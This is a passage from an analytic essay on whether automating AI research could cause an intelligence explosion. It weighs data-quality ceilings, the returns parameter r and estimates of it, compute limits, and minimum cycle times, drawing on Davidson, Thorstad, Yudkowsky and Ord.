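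Better data may have contributed more to past progress than better models did. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained networks using different combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and newer designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, data supplied about two thirds of the progress, measured in doublings of compute efficiency. These runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, so they would have missed any advantage of the new designs that appears only at larger scale.

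People improved those collections mostly by finding, filtering and rearranging existing human work. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build training exercises out of real software. Davidson calls the best data available from these methods the human-quality ceiling. To go beyond it, AIs would have to make better data than any that exists, for example by thinking for a long time to solve a problem and then training a successor to reach the solution quickly. This is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer can be easier than solving it. But making such data is harder than copying an expert, and the thinking uses scarce compute.

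The other worry is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Current models understand the transformer because they have learned from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that involve it. No such material would exist for a replacement that an AI had just invented. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because current models need many examples to understand a new idea well. An AI might therefore match human researchers when working with existing methods but fall behind them when working with its own inventions. It could write a large and varied set of explanations and examples to train its successors, but that would take time and compute.

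Epoch's second test of Fable 5 looks like a small case of this. The model had the full text of the SDPO paper but couldn't match the results people had achieved with the method. Poor experimental technique or something else could also explain the failure, but it is roughly what one would expect from a model that had one paper to work from instead of the usual thousands.

Davidson replies that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose the steps of an intelligence explosion would otherwise take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the total time. He also points out that in many fields the data have been approaching the human-quality ceiling for some time. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect of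 the ceiling is probably small.

The reply depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each step, so that the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. But Davidson has a good reason to expect the paradigm tax to shrink. The research is meant to produce AIs that learn from fewer examples, and the tax no longer applies once they can learn a new idea from only a few.

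The case is weaker for data quality. Above the ceiling, AIs may have to make a larger effort at the start and may also get less improvement from each doubling of effort. Those smaller gains would lower r, much as the lack of growing compute would, and Patel and Han's figures suggest that a large part of progress is at risk. But a smarter AI should also be better at making data. There is no reliable estimate of either effect.

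If the AIs find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, Davidson expects them to need real-world data for each job, but not for long. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AIs would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. This last stage depends heavily on the outside world, and Davidson accepts that some organisations might refuse to share what they know.

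### Why mathematics moved first

In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures in mathematics, but the models in Epoch's test could not match one new training method. Mathematics and AI research differ in several ways relevant to this question.

A mathematician can work entirely by thinking, and a proof checker can verify the result without a training run or a laboratory. The checker's output doesn't vary randomly, so one check is enough, whereas a 5% improvement in a learning algorithm may be due to chance and might take fifty runs to confirm. A proof is also just as valid for enormous numbers as for small ones, but a training method that outperforms another on small networks can do worse on large ones.

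Famous conjectures also differ from this kind of AI research problem because they are precise questions that people have already decided are worth answering. A system can try hundreds of them and succeed on a few, as OpenAI's did. "Find a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm" becomes precise only when somebody chooses the tasks, the amount of compute and the rules for a fair comparison. A proof checker doesn't help with choosing interesting questions in mathematics, so the recent breakthroughs don't show how well AIs would do at that.

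Some AI research does resemble mathematics. A computer can score a new kernel within seconds, and the nanoGPT speedrun has a fixed target and takes only minutes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that AI research involves much more.

Pretraining research is in between, which makes Pachocki's forecast more plausible than it would be for most sciences. Loss on unseen text is a precise score that needs no human judge, and researchers can often predict it for a large model from a series of small ones. But each measurement requires a training run, and the final runs are some of the largest computations anyone performs. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm learns from less data. A company can lower the loss by training a bigger model on more text, which brings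 nobody closer to an algorithm that learns a new job from a few months of examples.

A good theory of learning would make the field more like mathematics, because an AI could calculate from a design how well the trained network would perform and reject most candidates without running them. Scaling laws predict only loss, and only after somebody has measured the curve. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

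## Whether harder improvements stop the process

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that improvements get harder to find. Premise 4 depends on whether an AI's ability to make them grows faster than the difficulty does.

### Chalmers's thesis and Fermi's pile

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th generation is more than ten times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above that of the first designer.

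Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the same issue as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its abilities to get faster computers or better algorithms, then use its increased abilities to do so again. The outcome depends on how much its abilities increase each round.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

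Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In a "fizzle", an AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w), because many searches need exponentially more computing for each equal gain. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work return 6 units, and reinvesting those raises the return to 6.000003. In a "combustion", AIs gradually speed up a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially. In an "explosion", an AI puts its gains straight back into its own software, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues for the explosion but presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

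### Ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

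Chalmers supported his thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It is little evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Similarly, among the self-modifying coding agents, an agent's score on programming tasks was a poor guide to how good its descendants became.

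Rapid growth can also stop. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Near the end of 2026, the population is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad's argument about measures of performance is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and concludes that intelligence probably grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, so it is also unclear what Chalmers's "proportionate" means.

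### A model with one parameter

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, avoid this problem by measuring how much research an AI can do. They assume that AIs have taken over all research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. They count software efficiency as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running twice as many AIs or by running better ones.

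In one example, a single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they require 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the research required less than doubles each time, while the number of AIs doubles.

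The returns parameter r is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort, which includes all the research anyone has ever done on the subject. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Since twice as many AIs are doing it,

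time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The ratio is below 1 when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Research for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1.64 times | 2.69 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.82 times | 1.35 times |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 3.5 months | 10 months |
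| Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | 4.8 months | 4.5 years |
| Time to become about a million times as efficient | 5.5 months | 91 years |

With r at 1.4, any number of doublings takes less than 5.6 months in total, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite by then. The model must therefore stop being accurate at some earlier point. With r at 0.7, the process gradually slows, but the first year could still be alarming.

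In Thorstad's example of computer chips, research increased eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. In this model, that implies an r of about 5. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, each would have taken a little over half as long as the one before. That did not happen, because chips were not doing the research and new factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson warn that such figures for hardware may be too high, because practice and larger scale, as well as research, made factories cheaper to run. Still, progress can clearly accelerate while research productivity falls, as long as productivity falls slowly enough.

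### What "harder" changes

If meta-optimisation is so hard that every improvement takes ten times as much research as the table assumes, all the times in the table become ten times as long. With r at 1.4, the thousandfold gain takes four years instead of 4.8 months, but each doubling still takes 0.82 times as long as the one before. The extra difficulty slows the process but doesn't change whether it accelerates, like the constant handicap in Davidson's argument about data.

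The standard objection compares the meta-level with the object level, whereas r compares each meta-level improvement with the next. So r could be above or below 1 even if meta-optimisation is always harder than object-level work and amortisation never makes up for the extra effort. The objection matters more for when the process starts. The model assumes AIs that can already do all the research, and until such AIs exist, people have to do at least part of it. If the meta-level is very hard, that stage could last a long time.

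If meta-optimisation gets harder as the system improves, r falls, and there are reasons to expect this. One is that noise makes smaller gains harder to detect, so making the same total progress through gains half as large takes eight times as many tests. If the available gains halved in size with every doubling of efficiency, and testing were the only thing that took time, r would be one third and each doubling would take four times as long as the last. Another reason is that some methods show their advantage only in large training runs, so the tests may have to get larger.

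### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed AIs doing all the research, so the estimates of r come from the history of research by people. The basic method is to divide the time cumulative research takes to double by the time efficiency takes to double. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months, so efficiency doubled at that rate. If cumulative research doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6 / 9 = 1.4.

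Efficiency is much easier to measure than research effort. To estimate research effort in image recognition, Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and used a statistical model to account for some of the uncertainty. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
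| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't even establish that r is above 1. The programs for SAT, linear programming and chess also had little to do with modern AI. Eth and Davidson think the efficiency figures leave out some progress. They suggest that counting improvements made after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities would perhaps double it again. They guess that r is between 1 and 4. These adjustments are much less certain than the measurements, and they account for most of the upper part of that range.

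Counting the authors in a field misses research from other fields that contributed to its progress. Language models, for example, have borrowed many ideas from image recognition. Some of the progress also came from better data or growing compute rather than from the authors' research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

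That calculation holds only if software has a lot of room to improve. In the simple model above, the pace of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r. For progress to become ten times as fast, software must become about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. Software's efficiency on any fixed set of chips has some limit, and r must fall as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above human ability. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how far above human ability the limit is.

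### What limited compute does to the estimates

The companies behind recent progress kept buying more chips, while the model holds the number of chips fixed. If this difference halves r, as in the case Davidson considers, r falls from 1.4 to 0.7, and the second column of the table applies instead of the first.

Another way to allow for limited compute is to change how much the extra AIs contribute. A company that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute might have a research speed proportional to

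L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)

where L is research labour and K is compute. If K is fixed, doubling the number of AIs makes research only 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times as fast. With r at 1.4, each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.64 / 1.26 = 1.30 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. For it to accelerate, r would have to be above 3. This amounts to dividing r by three before comparing it with 1, which turns the range of 1.2 to 1.9 into 0.4 to 0.63.

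The formula falls between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily labour can replace compute. If the higher estimate is right, the penalty becomes small once there are enough AIs. If the lower estimate is right, extra AIs don't speed up research at all, whatever r is. So this uncertainty matters at least as much as the uncertainty about r.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from how much current AIs speed up research. It then adds two effects of better algorithms: the remaining discoveries are harder, and more capable AIs help to make them. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% once both effects are included.

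By its rough calculation, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest the figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. So the condition was not met in September 2026, but the figure has been rising. The 9% estimate depends on how much engineers think AI helps them, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

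Even if the condition is met, the acceleration might be narrow. AIs could quickly get better at improving their own efficiency, where a computer can score the results, without getting much better at jobs a computer can't score. This would satisfy premise 4 for software research but would not produce an algorithm that is good at everything.

### A minimum time for each cycle

The simple model reaches infinity partly because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a system has to design a change, make it and test it before it can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

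In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which computers take two years to double in speed and AIs running on those computers do the research. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that growth by cycles reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit even though each cycle is shorter than the last.

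If no cycle can be shorter than a day, at most 365 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, something that grows 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third will be about 310 times as large after a year if the pattern continues.

Meta-optimisation probably has such a minimum. In the table's first column, the twentieth doubling takes about 17 hours, whereas Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. A system that has to train a network to find out whether a new learning rule is better must wait for the training to finish. More chips would let it test more rules at once, but some parts of training have to happen one after another. If a 100-day cycle consists of 90 days of thinking and programming and a 10-day training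 run that can't be shortened, making the thinking and programming instantaneous still leaves a 10-day cycle.

Fermi's pile had a similar delay. About 0.6% of its neutrons appeared late, and without them k would have been 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. Because the reaction depended on these late neutrons, its rate doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

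A company can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by continuing to improve an existing model instead of training a new one. An AI can also rewrite the software around itself within seconds. But Ord expects these very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside them stays the same, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the first two methods can go.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AIs shorten the cycle. Once the cycle reached its minimum length, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the remaining improvements ran out. He also shows that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth would continue to infinity, because that depends on all the later cycles. This supports Thorstad's complaint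 about the Turing example, but it also means that a sceptic who measured r below 1 today could not rule out growth to infinity.

The process can still be fast if cycles have a minimum length, because each cycle can bring a large gain. If each cycle took three months and made the software eight times as efficient, the software would be about 4,000 times as efficient after a year.
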